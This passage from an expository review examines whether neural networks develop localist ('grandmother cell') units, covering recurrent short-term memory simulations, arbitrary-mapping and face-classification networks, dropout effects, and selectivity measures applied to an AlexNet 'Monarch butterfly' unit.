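| 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 |

These results fit the idea that superposition makes units selective, at least for lists of up to five words. They don't show that selective units solve the problem, since the networks trained on seven-word lists had as many selective units as any of the other networks and still failed most of the time. The study also didn't settle whether the networks could generalize, because a word outside the vocabulary had no output unit and so the network couldn't recall it.

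### Familiar and novel words in four training conditions

For their next study, published at the end of 2015, the team gave the network outputs that could spell any word. The network had 30 input units in three groups of ten, for the first consonant, the vowel and the last consonant. (Pairs such as "ea" and "oo" counted as single vowels.) Each word activated one unit in each group, which allows 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 words. The output layer had the same 30 units, and the network's answer was the word spelled by the three most active ones. The input and output layers each had an additional unit that marked the end of the list. A layer of 200 sigmoid hidden units with recurrent connections linked the two.

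Bowers and colleagues chose training vocabularies of 30 and 300 words at random, while ensuring that all letters and pairs of letters occurred about equally often. Each letter therefore appeared in about three words of the small vocabulary and about 30 words of the large one. The novel words were new only as combinations of letters, because the training words had included each of their letters in the same position.

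Training lists grew from one word to nine and then started again at one. The network had to repeat each list in order. Training continued until it recalled lists of six familiar words half the time, roughly as often as people do. The researchers then tested it on lists of one to nine words, either all familiar or all novel.

Two more networks were trained on the same vocabularies, one word at a time, to separate two possible reasons for failure on novel words. A network trained on single words should also fail if 30 words were too few to learn how words are built, but it should do better if the difficulty came from holding several words at once.

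| Training | Vocabulary | Training trials | Familiar words | Novel words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 30 | 3 million | 50% for lists of six | catastrophically bad |
| Lists | 300 | 15 million | 50% for lists of six | nearly as good as familiar words |
| One at a time | 30 | 20,000 | 100% | 59% |
| One at a time | 300 | 30,000 | 100% | 98% |

When Bowers and colleagues continued the single-word training to one million trials, recall of novel words rose to 81 percent for the small vocabulary and 100 percent for the large one. The network could therefore learn a good deal about how the novel words were structured from a sample of 30 words. They concluded that recall of novel words was poor after list training at least in part because of how the network handled superposition. They suggested that it had learned a lexical bias, as Botvinick and Plaut's account would predict.

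Vocabulary size also mattered. In the single-word networks, which had no superposition, increasing the vocabulary from 30 to 300 words raised recall of novel words from 59 to 98 percent.

### Bands that separate letters and mix familiar with novel words

The researchers presented all 1,000 words one at a time to each of the four networks and made a jitterplot for every hidden unit, with dark crosses for familiar words and light ones for novel words. In three of the networks, they found no pattern in any of the 200 plots. Bands appeared only in the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary, where many units had low activation for one group of words and high activation for another.

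Hidden unit 18 is the clearest example, with one band near 0 and another near 1. All the words in the upper band contain the letter K, and none in the lower band do. K is one of the ten possible first consonants, so 100 of the 1,000 words contain it. About 30 of these would have been in the training vocabulary and about 70 novel.

Both bands contain dark and light crosses, whereas a unit that signalled familiarity would have put the dark crosses in one band and the light crosses in the other. A researcher who knows only that unit 18 is active can tell that the word contains a K, but not whether the network has seen that word before. The other bands that the team could interpret also grouped familiar and novel words together by a shared letter.

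The task didn't require the network to behave otherwise, since it only had to repeat words, not judge whether they were new. The recordings also don't rule out information about familiarity in the hidden layer. Bowers and colleagues measured selectivity for letters only, and a slight difference spread over many units would not produce a band in any single plot.

The way the inputs reach unit 18 suggests how it could treat old and new words alike. When a single word arrives, the unit's net input is the sum of three weights, one for each letter, plus a constant that includes the bias and the effect of the network's starting state. Suppose the weight for K is 6, the weights for the other first consonants are 0, all the vowels and last consonants have weights between −0.5 and 0.5, and the constant is −3. These numbers are invented, but they produce the right kind of unit:

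| Words | Net input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| With K | 2 to 4 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| Without K | −4 to −2 | 0.02 to 0.12 |

Such a unit largely passes on the signal from the K input. It responds to a novel word with K because that word activates the same input unit as familiar words with K.

The letter units are a little less surprising because each letter already had its own input unit, so the network didn't have to discover the letters. However, the other three networks had the same inputs and did not develop letter units. In the 2014 study, letter units also appeared when each letter was a pattern over three input units, so having one input unit per letter doesn't fully explain them.

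### A signed score for the gap between two sets of activations

To count such units, Bowers and colleagues used a selectivity score from their 2014 study. It takes one unit and one letter, divides the words into those with the letter and those without it, and measures the smallest difference in activation between the two sets. There are two cases in which the sets are completely separate:

- If every word with the letter activates the unit more than every word without it, the score is the lowest activation in the first set minus the highest in the second. It is positive, and the unit is an ON unit for that letter.
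- If every word with the letter activates the unit less, the score is the highest activation in the first set minus the lowest in the second. It is negative, and the unit is an OFF unit.

In the invented example, the lowest activation for a word with K is 0.88 and the highest for a word without K is 0.12, so the score is 0.76. The real unit 18 scored 0.73. A score of 1 requires an activation of 1 for every word with the letter and 0 for every other word, and a score of −1 requires the reverse.

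Bowers and colleagues don't say how they scored overlapping sets, although most units have them. They can't have used the formula for ON units. If words with and without K both produced activations from 0 to 1, that formula would give 0 − 1 = −1, which is also the score of a perfect OFF unit. Martin's version of the measure gives overlapping sets a score of 0. Bowers and colleagues must have done something with a similar effect, because no unit in the three networks without bands scored above 0.1 or below −0.1.

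The score depends on only the two words closest to the gap, so a single exception among 1,000 can turn a positive score into an overlap. But a unit can pass a criterion of 0.1 even if both words' activations are near the middle of the range, such as 0.56 for its least active K word and 0.44 for its most active other word.

In the network with bands, 33 units had scores beyond 0.1. Four of them were OFF units, for the vowels i, o and u and the consonant v. Fourteen units met the stricter criterion of 0.5, each for a different letter, and none was an OFF unit. Unit 155 had the highest score, 0.99, for the letter i.

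Bowers and colleagues report that the 33 units covered 23 of the 30 letters, but their list of the units includes only 22 letters. All ten vowels are in the list, while b, c, g, h, l, p, s and t are missing. At the 0.5 criterion, more than half of the letters had no unit.

The team repeated all four simulations five times. Localist units again emerged only after training on lists from the large vocabulary, with an average of 23.8 selective codes at the 0.1 criterion and 12.4 at the 0.5 criterion. The standard deviations were 3.35 and 2.61, so the result did not depend on one particular starting point.

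### Most of the units active for a word were not selective

The team also plotted the rows of the table, with one plot for each word and one cross for each hidden unit, to see whether sparseness had changed along with selectivity. Sparseness had changed only slightly: a word activated 20 percent of the hidden units above 0.5 in the network trained on lists from the small vocabulary, and 14 percent in the network trained on lists from the large one. Bowers and colleagues attributed this small decrease to the new letter units, since each was inactive for most words.

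Fourteen percent of 200 units is 28 active units. Each of the 29 ON units responded to the 100 words that contained its letter, so an average word activated about three of them. Most of the other 25 or so active units must have been unselective by the team's criterion. The network's response to a word therefore combined the activity of a few letter units with a much larger distributed pattern.

The network shows that localist units can exist within a population that responds densely. Bowers and colleagues used this result against a common argument in neuroscience for rejecting grandmother cells, which is that too many neurons respond to any one stimulus. The network's activity was much denser than that of the cortex, where, by one estimate, fewer than 1 percent of neurons are active at any moment.

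### Earlier networks and a control for difficulty

If localist units are what allows these networks to recall novel items, it should be possible to predict which of the earlier networks had them. Bowers and colleagues re-created three of those networks, recorded their hidden units, and also analysed the original model from 2006:

| Network | Trained on | Recall of novel items | Units at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
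| Botvinick and Plaut, 2006 | single letters | none possible | 0 |
| Bowers, Damian and Davis, 2009 | 25 letters, each a pattern of five active units | near zero | 0 |
| Botvinick and Plaut, 2009 | 999 of 1,000 syllables | successful | 18 |
| Bowers, Damian and Davis, 2009 | 500 of 600 syllables | similar to familiar items | 12 |

The prediction held in every case. Botvinick and Plaut's 2009 network had only 75 hidden units and trained on lists of at most three syllables, so the pattern was not specific to one design.

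The two kinds of network also had different kinds of items, so the comparison is less clean than it looks in the table. The syllables were made of reusable letters, each with its own input unit. In the second network, each letter was an arbitrary pattern, so what the network had learned about old letters didn't help it much in recalling a new one. The syllable networks could therefore have generalized better because of their inputs, regardless of their hidden units.

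Difficulty was another possible explanation for the localist units. Lists from the large vocabulary took 15 million trials to learn, far more than any other condition, and long training might make units selective regardless of superposition. To test this, the researchers went back to single words from the large vocabulary and made the task harder by taking away hidden units:

| | 100 hidden units | 50 hidden units | 25 hidden units | 10 hidden units |
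|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel words recalled | 99.8% | 96.7% | 88.3% | 83.9% |
| Training trials | 100,000 | 200,000 | 700,000 | 10 million |

None of the four networks had a unit that reached the 0.5 criterion, even though the smallest needed two thirds as many trials as the list network. But the smallest network had only ten hidden units for 30 letters, too few to dedicate one to each. The networks with 50 and 100 hidden units had enough, but they learned the task in a small fraction of the time that lists required. None of these networks combined a very difficult task with plenty of hidden units, so the control doesn't fully rule out difficulty as a cause.

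In the same control, all four networks recalled most novel words without any localist units at the 0.5 criterion, so a network doesn't need localist units to generalize. Feedforward networks, which have no recurrent connections, also often work without them when they learn one item at a time. Bowers and colleagues restrict their claim about localist units to networks that hold several items at once.

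### From selective units to the recall of novel words

Bowers and colleagues propose that with a small vocabulary, a lexical bias resolves most blends, so the network can keep its distributed representation. With a large vocabulary, they argue, too many combinations of familiar words fit the same blend for the bias to resolve it, so the network has to develop localist letter units. As a side effect, it can also recall novel words, because it no longer depends on the bias.

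A rough estimate shows that the first part of this account is plausible. Suppose the network retained only the letters of a six-word list in which no letter was repeated. There are 518,400 ways to sort those letters into words, but a network with a lexical bias would be limited to arrangements made up entirely of familiar words. With 30 familiar words out of 1,000, fewer than one list in twenty would have a second such arrangement. With 300, the average list would have about 500.

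The same estimate shows a weakness in the second part. It assumes that the network has identified exactly which letters were in the list, which is the most that letter units could represent if they were simply on or off. Some 500 solutions still remain. As with Rosenblatt's triangle and square, the network must also represent which letters belong together and the order of the words. The letter units might do this through intermediate activations, or the many unselective units might do it.

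It is also unclear whether letter units represent the same letter throughout a list. Bowers and colleagues trained the network on lists but recorded it on single words, so they don't know whether unit 18 responds to a K in the fourth word as it does in the first. In an experiment on the 2014 task, Martin recorded units at every position and found that only about a third of the selective ones kept their preference throughout. His units were less selective than those in the original study, so the proportion might not apply to the original network.

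The link between localist units and generalization is a correlation. When the researchers changed the vocabulary, both selectivity and recall of novel words changed. But a larger vocabulary can improve recall of novel words without making any unit selective, as it did in the single-word networks. The main study compared only two vocabulary sizes. Testing intermediate sizes would show whether localist units and recall of novel words appear at the same point or one comes first.

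If generalization depends on localist units, the network should recall novel lists of words like "cat", whose letters have no unit at the 0.5 criterion, much less well than novel lists of words like "kin", whose letters all have one. There are 128 words like "cat". Bowers and colleagues don't report this comparison, but when they removed the K unit, the network still recalled 99 percent of the single words without a K. It must therefore have recalled the great majority of the 128, most of which were novel. But single words don't create a blend, so the test would have to use lists.

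Martin's thesis, which Bowers and Davis supervised, raises a more basic doubt about the effect of superposition. Martin tried to reproduce the 2014 study with different software and found no trained unit that scored 0.5 or higher. Longer lists did not lead to more selective units. Letter units were also more common with the small vocabulary than with the large one, the opposite of the original result.

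His most successful networks used long short-term memory units, a type of recurrent unit with gates that control what it stores and forgets. They recalled 98 percent of seven-word lists from the 300-word vocabulary without error. None of their units completely separated the words containing a given letter from the rest. The original network had an accuracy of only 20 percent in the same condition, with 28 letter units on average. So a network can hold several words at once without localist units, and do so much more accurately than the original network did.

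Martin also recorded networks before any training and found about as many selective units as after it. With the 30-word vocabulary, around 27 of 200 units separated the three words containing a particular letter from all the others. He was surprised by how common this was, but words that share a letter share inputs, so even random weights tend to give them similar activations. Chance is a much less likely explanation for unit 18, which separated 100 words from 900 with a wide gap.

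These experiments are not an exact replication. Martin's networks failed to learn with the original settings, so he had to change the training procedure. He could not explain why his results differed. He also used the 2014 task, in which a network can't recall novel words at all. His results show that superposition doesn't always produce localist units, but they don't show whether the units in the 2015 network helped it to generalize.

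The words may have favoured localist units. As Martin points out, every "a" was identical, whereas handwritten digits or photographs of the same object vary. The words were in random order, so the network had no grammar or meaning to learn. Under these conditions, a network loses little by devoting a unit to one letter. It might lose more in a language, where words resemble each other in meaning and predict one another, although it would also have more information to keep apart.

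Bowers and colleagues treat the network mainly as a possible explanation of selective neurons. In an influential 1995 theory, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus uses sparse, selective codes to learn quickly without overwriting old memories, while the cortex uses distributed codes to generalize. Bowers and colleagues reply that the cortex also supports short-term memory, which could put pressure on its neurons to become selective. They say that the evidence for selective neurons comes from neuroscience and that their simulations only suggest why such neurons exist.

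That explanation assumes that the brain keeps the items of a list active together in the same population of neurons. Bowers and colleagues describe models that do not do this. Some store the list in temporary changes to connection weights and reactivate one item at a time. A network could also alternate rapidly between the patterns for JOHN and PAUL, so that the two never blend. If the brain uses either method, it can remember several words with distributed codes, and short-term memory does not explain why its neurons would become selective.

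## Networks trained on one item at a time

Superposition can't be the only cause of localist units, because the 1995 logic network was trained on one problem at a time and still had its connective detector. However, the word networks trained on single words had no localist units.

Another possible cause is an arbitrary mapping, a task in which similar inputs need not have similar outputs. For example, the words "cat" and "cot" look alike but have unrelated meanings. A distributed code gives them similar patterns, which tend to have similar effects on the next layer, and this makes it harder to produce different meanings. A separate unit for each word avoids the problem because the two words then share no active hidden units. Some psychologists have proposed word units for a related reason, to explain how people read aloud irregular words such as "pint".

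### Twenty words and their meanings

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) chose an arbitrary mapping because local units seemed most useful there. They reasoned that if a distributed code could handle an arbitrary mapping, it could certainly handle tasks with some regularity to exploit.

They first worked out how it could be done. Suppose each hidden unit responds to a set of words, such as all four-letter words with the same beginning, and supports every feature of meaning that belongs to any word in its set. A feature switches on only if all the active hidden units support it. The features of "cat" always pass this test, because "cat" is in every active set. A wrong feature passes only if each of those sets happens to contain another word with that feature. The probability of this is

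f = (1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹)ᵘ

where p is the proportion of words that have the feature, w is the number of words in each set and u is the number of active hidden units. With ten active units, sets of 20 words and a feature that one word in a hundred has, f is about 1 in 40 million. If one word in five has the feature, f rises to 86 percent. The scheme therefore needs features that few words share.

The network that Hinton and colleagues then trained did not have this advantage. It had 30 input units for letters, 20 hidden units and 30 output units for features of meaning. Each of its 20 three-letter words had a random meaning, in which every feature was present with a probability of 0.2. By the formula, even sets of ten words with ten active units would activate nearly a quarter of the wrong features. However, training adjusted individual weights to avoid frequent errors, and connections among the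 output units shifted a nearly correct meaning towards a familiar one. After long training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time.

Hinton and colleagues concluded that each word did not have its own hidden unit, although the network had as many hidden units as words. Their main evidence was that removing one unit typically caused slightly more errors on several words, and no single word was lost. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of these it produced exactly the meaning of another word. If each word had depended on its own unit, about 500 tests, or one in twenty, should have failed.

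They also added noise to all the connections of the hidden units, which reduced accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent, and then retrained the network on all but a few of the words. Performance on the omitted words also improved substantially, although their meanings were unrelated to those of the other words. This makes sense if every weight helps to store many words, because retraining on some words then removes noise that affected the rest, which would not happen if each word had its own unit.

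Both experiments are good evidence that the network's performance on each word depended on many units. They are weaker evidence about what each unit responded to, because a unit could be selective for "cat" without being necessary for the network's performance on that word. Hinton and colleagues did not report the single-unit recordings that would have settled this.

### Random patterns and photographs of faces

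In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) recorded the hidden units of networks that learned arbitrary mappings. They point out that each hidden unit in the 1986 network also had strong connections to several output units, which had seemed to suggest a distributed code. But a unit dedicated to "cat" would need strong connections to all the features of "cat", so this pattern of weights doesn't distinguish a localist code from a distributed one.

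They ran three simulations with feedforward networks of sigmoid units, each with one hidden layer and 50 output units. Every input had its own output pattern in a one-to-one mapping, while all the inputs in a category shared one in a many-to-one mapping. The output patterns were random, with half the units on.

| Simulation | Inputs | Mapping | Localist units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 500 or 1,000 random patterns | one-to-one | none in 36 conditions |
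| 2 | 500 random patterns in 50 categories | many-to-one | none |
| 3, first version | 400 photographs of 40 people | one-to-one | none |
| 3, second version | the same photographs | many-to-one | six on average |

Vankov and Bowers used the gap score from the short-term memory studies and called a unit localist if its score was above 0.5 or below −0.5. They found no localist units in the first two simulations, even when they lowered the threshold to 0.4 and 0.3.

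The first simulation had 36 conditions, which combined three training set sizes, three hidden layer sizes and four input densities, from 20 to 80 percent of input units on. Each condition used ten networks. The paper lists the hidden layer sizes as 100, 500 and 1,000 units in one place and 100, 200 and 400 in another. Either way, the networks that learned only 100 pairs had enough hidden units to dedicate one to each pair, so a shortage of units can't explain the result.

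The score is very strict when applied to a single input. A unit that responded strongly to just two inputs out of 1,000 would score close to 0, although it would be highly selective in the ordinary sense. The first simulation therefore rules out units selective for a single item in these networks, but it does not show how narrowly the units were tuned.

In the second simulation, Vankov and Bowers tested whether units might instead become localist for a category, as the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" responds to many photographs of one person. They gave each category ten patterns and varied the similarity within and between categories, but found no localist units in any combination.

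Localist units first appeared in networks trained on photographs. These were black-and-white images of 45 by 37 pixels, ten for each person, and each pixel set one of 1,665 input units to a value between 0 and 1. None of the 500 hidden units was localist when each photograph had its own output, but when all the photographs of a person shared an output, some units responded to only one person. Unit 312, for example, was active only for the ninth person in the set.

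The paper gives an average of six person-specific codes "out of 20 people", although the training set contained 40 people. It also shows the scores from one network, where 16 units scored above 0.3. Bowers later described all 16 as localist, but Martin counts only nine above the 0.5 criterion.

These results count against two explanations of localist units. An arbitrary mapping is evidently not enough to produce them, since the most arbitrary tasks produced none. Difficulty is not enough either, because the one-to-one version of the face task took almost six times as many training trials as the version that produced localist units. Vankov and Bowers admitted that they had no good intuitions about the cause of this contrast. The photographs, unlike the random patterns, had graded pixel values, but the two also differed in many other ways.

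### Ten artificial classes with a known feature in common

In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) generated inputs whose shared features they knew exactly. Each input consisted of 500 ones and zeros and belonged to one of ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 positions, all set to 1 in every member of the class. The other 450 positions were random, with a third of them set to 1 in the standard version.

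This gave the network an easy way to recognize a class. A hidden unit could add up the 50 inputs in one block and get 50 for every member of the class, but only about 17 for a member of another class. Gale and colleagues call such a feature a short-cut.

Their standard network had sigmoid hidden units and, like the networks of Vankov and Bowers, 50 output units, half of them on for each class. It learned 500 inputs, 50 from each class. They counted a hidden unit as a local code if a gap of more than 0.05 separated its activations for one class from all its others. That threshold is a tenth of the usual one, and one of their two illustrated examples had a gap of only about 0.12.

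By this count, most networks had some local codes, usually in up to 10 percent of the hidden layer. The number depended on several properties of the network and its inputs:

- **Hidden-layer size.** The number of local codes peaked at 1,000 hidden units and the percentage at 500. There were about 20 local codes at both sizes, or 2 and 4 percent of the layer. Gale and colleagues suggest that still larger layers have so much spare capacity that they don't need such codes.
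- **Input sparsity.** Local codes were much more common when only a ninth of the random positions held a 1. The block then made up a larger part of each input, and any two members of a class were more alike than any two inputs from different classes.
- **Number of examples.** Networks trained on fewer examples of each class had more local codes.
- **Output coding.** When each class had a single output unit of its own, very few local codes appeared in the hidden layer.

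The last result is surprising because one might expect localist outputs to encourage localist hidden units. Gale and colleagues had used distributed outputs to avoid this effect. They suggested that a network benefits from a few local codes somewhere, and gains less from developing them in the hidden layer if the output layer already provides them. They predicted that local codes would be rare in the last hidden layer of deep networks, which usually have one output unit per class. Martin later trained networks with four hidden layers and found higher selectivity in the last hidden layer than in the first. This gives the prediction little support, though it doesn't directly test the effect of the output code.

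Gale and colleagues tested whether the shared block mattered by randomly setting some of its ones to zero in each input. The number of local codes fell as more ones were removed, and none remained when about 40 percent were gone. At that point, a member of the class still had about 30 ones in its block, compared with the 17 expected in other inputs. The block therefore still helped identify the class, but no unit separated the class from all the others.

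They also varied dropout, a training technique that temporarily disables a random share of the hidden units:

| Units disabled during training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of local codes | 18 | 16 | 21 | 35 | 74 |

At 90 percent dropout, networks had an average of 74 local codes each, with a range of 0 to 125. Since there were only ten classes, many of these were duplicates. Gale and colleagues argue that duplicates protect against noise, because disabling a fifth of the units always removes part of a distributed pattern but usually leaves any particular localist unit intact. At the 20 to 50 percent dropout that people normally use, the number of local codes increased little or not at all.

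Gale and colleagues calculate that a class of 50 inputs would separate from the other 450 by chance with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁷¹. The calculation treats the inputs as unrelated, but members of a class share 50 active inputs. An untrained network would have been a better baseline, given how many selective units Martin found in his untrained network. Vankov and Bowers checked their network before training and found no unit beyond 0.1.

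### Units that switch off for one class

Some units were selectively off, like the OFF units for letters in the short-term memory study. In the clearest case, Martin trained networks on clothing images and found a unit with an activation of 0 for every image of one class and 1 for every other image. He describes it as the only perfectly selective unit in his thesis.

A unit that is selectively off gives the next layer the same information as one that is selectively on. If σ is the sigmoid function and z the net input, then σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so reversing the sign of a unit's bias and incoming weights turns an activation of 0.9 into 0.1. If we also reverse the sign of its outgoing weights and adjust the biases of the next layer, the network's output stays the same. The two are not equivalent for a brain cell, because spikes use energy and a selectively off cell would have to fire almost all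 the time. Gale and colleagues suggest that this is why selective neurons are usually selectively on.

### Why one study found local codes and the other did not

The standard network of Gale and colleagues closely resembles the second simulation of Vankov and Bowers. Both used sigmoid units, 500 training patterns, many-to-one mappings and distributed outputs, yet one had about 20 local codes and the other none. They differed in several respects:

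| | Vankov and Bowers, simulation 2 | Gale and colleagues, standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 50 | 10 |
| Patterns in each class | 10 | 50 |
| Length of training | until the error was small | 45,000 passes through the set |
| Lowest score that counted | 0.3 | above 0.05 |

The criterion is the most obvious reason for the different counts. Gale and colleagues illustrate two units, with scores of about 0.12 and −0.2, and neither would have counted in the earlier study. The length of training may also have contributed. Vankov and Bowers stopped after about 30 passes at most, if a trial was one presentation of one pattern. Gale and colleagues found that selectivity scores kept increasing as the error fell, so longer training could have pushed more units over a threshold.

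The difference is harder to attribute to shared features. In the second simulation, two patterns from the same category agreed on about 90 percent of their inputs in the conditions where category members were most similar, compared with only about 60 percent for two members of a class in the standard network of Gale and colleagues. Shared features may be necessary for localist units, but they were evidently not sufficient for a score of 0.3.

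The activation function can't explain the difference, since both networks used sigmoid units, but it may matter elsewhere. Gale and colleagues found slightly more local codes with rectified linear units. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (2024), a theoretical analysis, predicts that large groups of units share the same patterns of response to the classes in networks of sigmoid units, whereas only a few units have such patterns in networks of rectified linear units. A pattern can include several classes, so neither prediction implies that a unit is localist.

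### Selectivity when inputs and outputs match

Martin suspected that Vankov and Bowers had missed real differences between their conditions because the gap score is 0 for any unit whose classes overlap even slightly. He repeated a modified version of the second simulation with a graded measure. For a given class, the score is the proportion of its members that activate the unit above a threshold minus the proportion of other inputs that do, using the threshold that makes this difference largest. The score is 1 if the class is completely separate and close to 0 if the unit hardly distinguishes it.

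The average score was 0.81 when the members of each class were very similar and the classes were quite different. It was between 0.58 and 0.65 when two members of a class were no more alike than two inputs from different classes. Selectivity was highest for systematic mappings, in which similar inputs share an output, and lowest for arbitrary ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for separate word units, but that argument concerns single items, and Martin measured selectivity for classes.

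He found the same relationship with photographs of handwritten digits. When he randomly reassigned the labels among eight of the ten digits, the average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29. When he instead marked each of five digits with four pixels in a position unique to that digit, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.60. Marking all ten digits raised it only to 0.55, which he could not explain. Many of the networks trained on shuffled labels also failed to learn the task fully, so their lower selectivity may partly reflect poorer learning.

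Systematic mappings plausibly explain the face results. Photographs of one person resemble each other, and a network can use this resemblance when the photographs share an output. When each photograph has its own output, the network has to tell similar photographs apart, and a unit that responds equally to all ten photographs of a person is less useful. Graded pixel values probably matter less, since Martin found only slightly higher selectivity with continuous inputs than with binary ones. Nobody has tested this on the photographs, for instance by reducing every pixel to black or white before training.

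The resemblance might also explain why only some people had localist units. In the network that Vankov and Bowers illustrate, the 16 units above 0.3 covered ten of the 40 people, with four units for one person and three for another. Martin suggests that glasses, hair or skin tone made some people easier to separate, or that some of the random output patterns were more alike than others. The network had also learned the outputs for the other 30 people, though none of them had a localist unit.

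## A butterfly unit in an image classifier

AlexNet is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories of objects and animals. Its success in 2012 began the current era of neural network research. Of the 60 photographs that most strongly activate unit 1199 in its hidden layer fc6, 59 show a Monarch butterfly. This makes the unit look like a Monarch detector, but its most common activation for a photograph of a Monarch is 0.

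In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin and colleagues recorded this unit and thousands of others, and concluded that networks of this kind have no object detectors in their hidden layers. Earlier researchers had reported many. The two groups used different measures of selectivity and meant different things by "detector".

### Recording 721,536 photographs

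AlexNet is a convolutional network. Each unit in its first five main layers, conv1 to conv5, is a small filter that the network applies at many positions in the image, so it can respond to the same pattern wherever it appears. Layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 ordinary hidden units each. The output layer, fc8, has one unit for each of the 1,000 categories, and a last step called the softmax turns their activations into probabilities.

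Gale and colleagues showed AlexNet about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They analysed 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. A table with each unit's response to each of the kept photographs would have almost 3.8 billion entries. Because AlexNet had been trained on these photographs, the recordings don't show how the units respond to new ones.

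Keeping only the correctly classified photographs left some categories with many more than others. The Monarch category had 1,241, compared with an average of 722 per category, so AlexNet must have classified Monarchs unusually accurately. Even so, only one in 581 of the remaining photographs showed a Monarch.

In the jitterplot of unit 1199, the Monarch photographs span the whole range of activations, with a mean of 39.2. Seventy-two of them, or 5.8 percent, produced an activation of exactly 0. AlexNet classified those 72 correctly, although unit 1199 contributed nothing to the next layer. No gap in activation separates the Monarchs from other photographs, so the unit is not localist.

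### Precision among the strongest responses

The term "object detector" comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They trained a network with AlexNet's design on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly and cut each one down to the region responsible. Online workers then named the theme of the 60 images and marked those that didn't fit. The unit's precision was the proportion that did fit:

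precision = images of the category above the threshold / all images above the threshold

The threshold here is the activation that exactly 60 images reach. About 60 percent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 percent, the level Zhou and colleagues required before assigning a unit a concept. In the last pooling layer, which summarizes the output of conv5, 141 of the 256 units responded to objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. The network had received labels only for scenes, not for objects, but objects such as beds and lamps help to tell scenes apart. The number of units for each kind of object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for recognizing scenes (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

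Gale and colleagues replaced the workers' judgements with ImageNet's labels and counted how many of a unit's top 60 photographs belonged to a single category. Unit 1199 scored 59/60, or 0.98. An earlier version of the study, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), used the top 100 photographs, of which 95 were Monarchs. This precision of 95 percent was the highest in fc6, where the average was 12 percent.

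These 60 photographs are fewer than one in 10,000 of those recorded. The score would have been the same if the unit had been completely inactive for the other 1,182 photographs of Monarchs.

### Comparing average activations

Class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS, uses every photograph. It compares a unit's mean activation for one category, μ_A, with its mean for everything else, μ_notA:

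CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_notA) / (μ_A + μ_notA)

If all the activations are 0 or higher and the category has the higher mean, the score ranges from 0, when the means are equal, to 1, when the unit is active only for that category. For example, if unit 1199 had a mean activation of 3 (an invented value) for photographs without Monarchs, its score for Monarchs would be (39.2 − 3)/(39.2 + 3) = 0.86.

That would be an ordinary score for this layer. Gale and colleagues found in 2019 that the average unit in fc6 scored 0.84 for its best category, meaning that its activation for this category was about 11.5 times its average for the rest. However, the average score for a unit's second-best category was 0.82, or about ten times the rest. Each score compares one category with the average over the 999 others, so a unit that is inactive for most categories can score highly for dozens of unrelated ones. For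 example, one unit in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common category among the 100 photographs that activated it most.

Gale and colleagues also constructed artificial cases with ten categories of 100 images each. A unit that responded to only one image scored 1, the same as a perfect grandmother cell. A unit that was highly active for every image, but always slightly more active for one category, scored only 0.06, even though its activations separated that category completely. These problems also affect a 2018 study in which Ari Morcos and colleagues used CCMAS to ask whether selective units are important to a network's performance.

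### Misses and false alarms

Two further quantities describe what happens at a given threshold:

recall = images of the category above the threshold / all images of the category

specificity = other images below the threshold / all other images

Recall at perfect precision is the proportion of a category's images that activate the unit more strongly than every image from outside the category. A localist unit that is selectively on scores 1. Unit 1199 can score at most 59/1,241, or 4.8 percent, because its 60 strongest responses include one to a photograph that isn't of a Monarch.

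Maximum informedness uses the threshold that gives the best balance between the two quantities:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Martin used this graded measure for handwritten digits. Unit 1199's score of 0.82 out of a possible 1 is less impressive than it sounds, given the number of photographs.

A score of 0.82 could come from a recall of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.85. With 1,241 Monarchs and 720,295 other photographs, this would mean about 1,200 hits and 108,000 false alarms. The real recall must be slightly lower, since no threshold above 0 can include the 72 Monarchs at 0. That limits recall to 0.94, which would make the specificity 0.88 and the number of false alarms about 86,000. With either pair of values, about 99 in every 100 photographs above the threshold show something other than a Monarch. (Gale and colleagues report over 99 percent, slightly more than these figures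 allow.)

The same recording therefore gives very different results at different thresholds:

| Threshold | Photographs above it | Monarchs among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 60 | 59 | 98% | 5% |
| Top 100 | 100 | 95 | 95% | 8% |
| Best informedness (recall 0.94, specificity 0.88) | about 87,600 | about 1,170 | 1.3% | 94% |

There are so many false alarms because Monarchs are rare. If half the photographs had shown Monarchs, precision at the threshold in the last row would have been 89 percent. Precision and the share of false alarms therefore depend on the mix of images as well as on the unit, while recall and specificity do not depend on how common the category is.

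### What a detector has to do

Unit 1199 comes close to being a Monarch detector if a detector must be active for most Monarchs and inactive for most other things, but it falls far short if most of the photographs that activate it must also show Monarchs. Its maximum informedness is 0.82, so any threshold that includes 90 percent of the Monarchs must also include at least 8 percent of the other photographs, which is more than 57,000.

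If the unit detected butterflies in general, that would explain at most about 6,500 of its roughly 86,000 false alarms, because ImageNet has only five other butterfly categories, with no more than about 1,300 photographs each. The unit might instead respond to something without its own label, such as an orange and black pattern. It would then detect a visual feature rather than an object.

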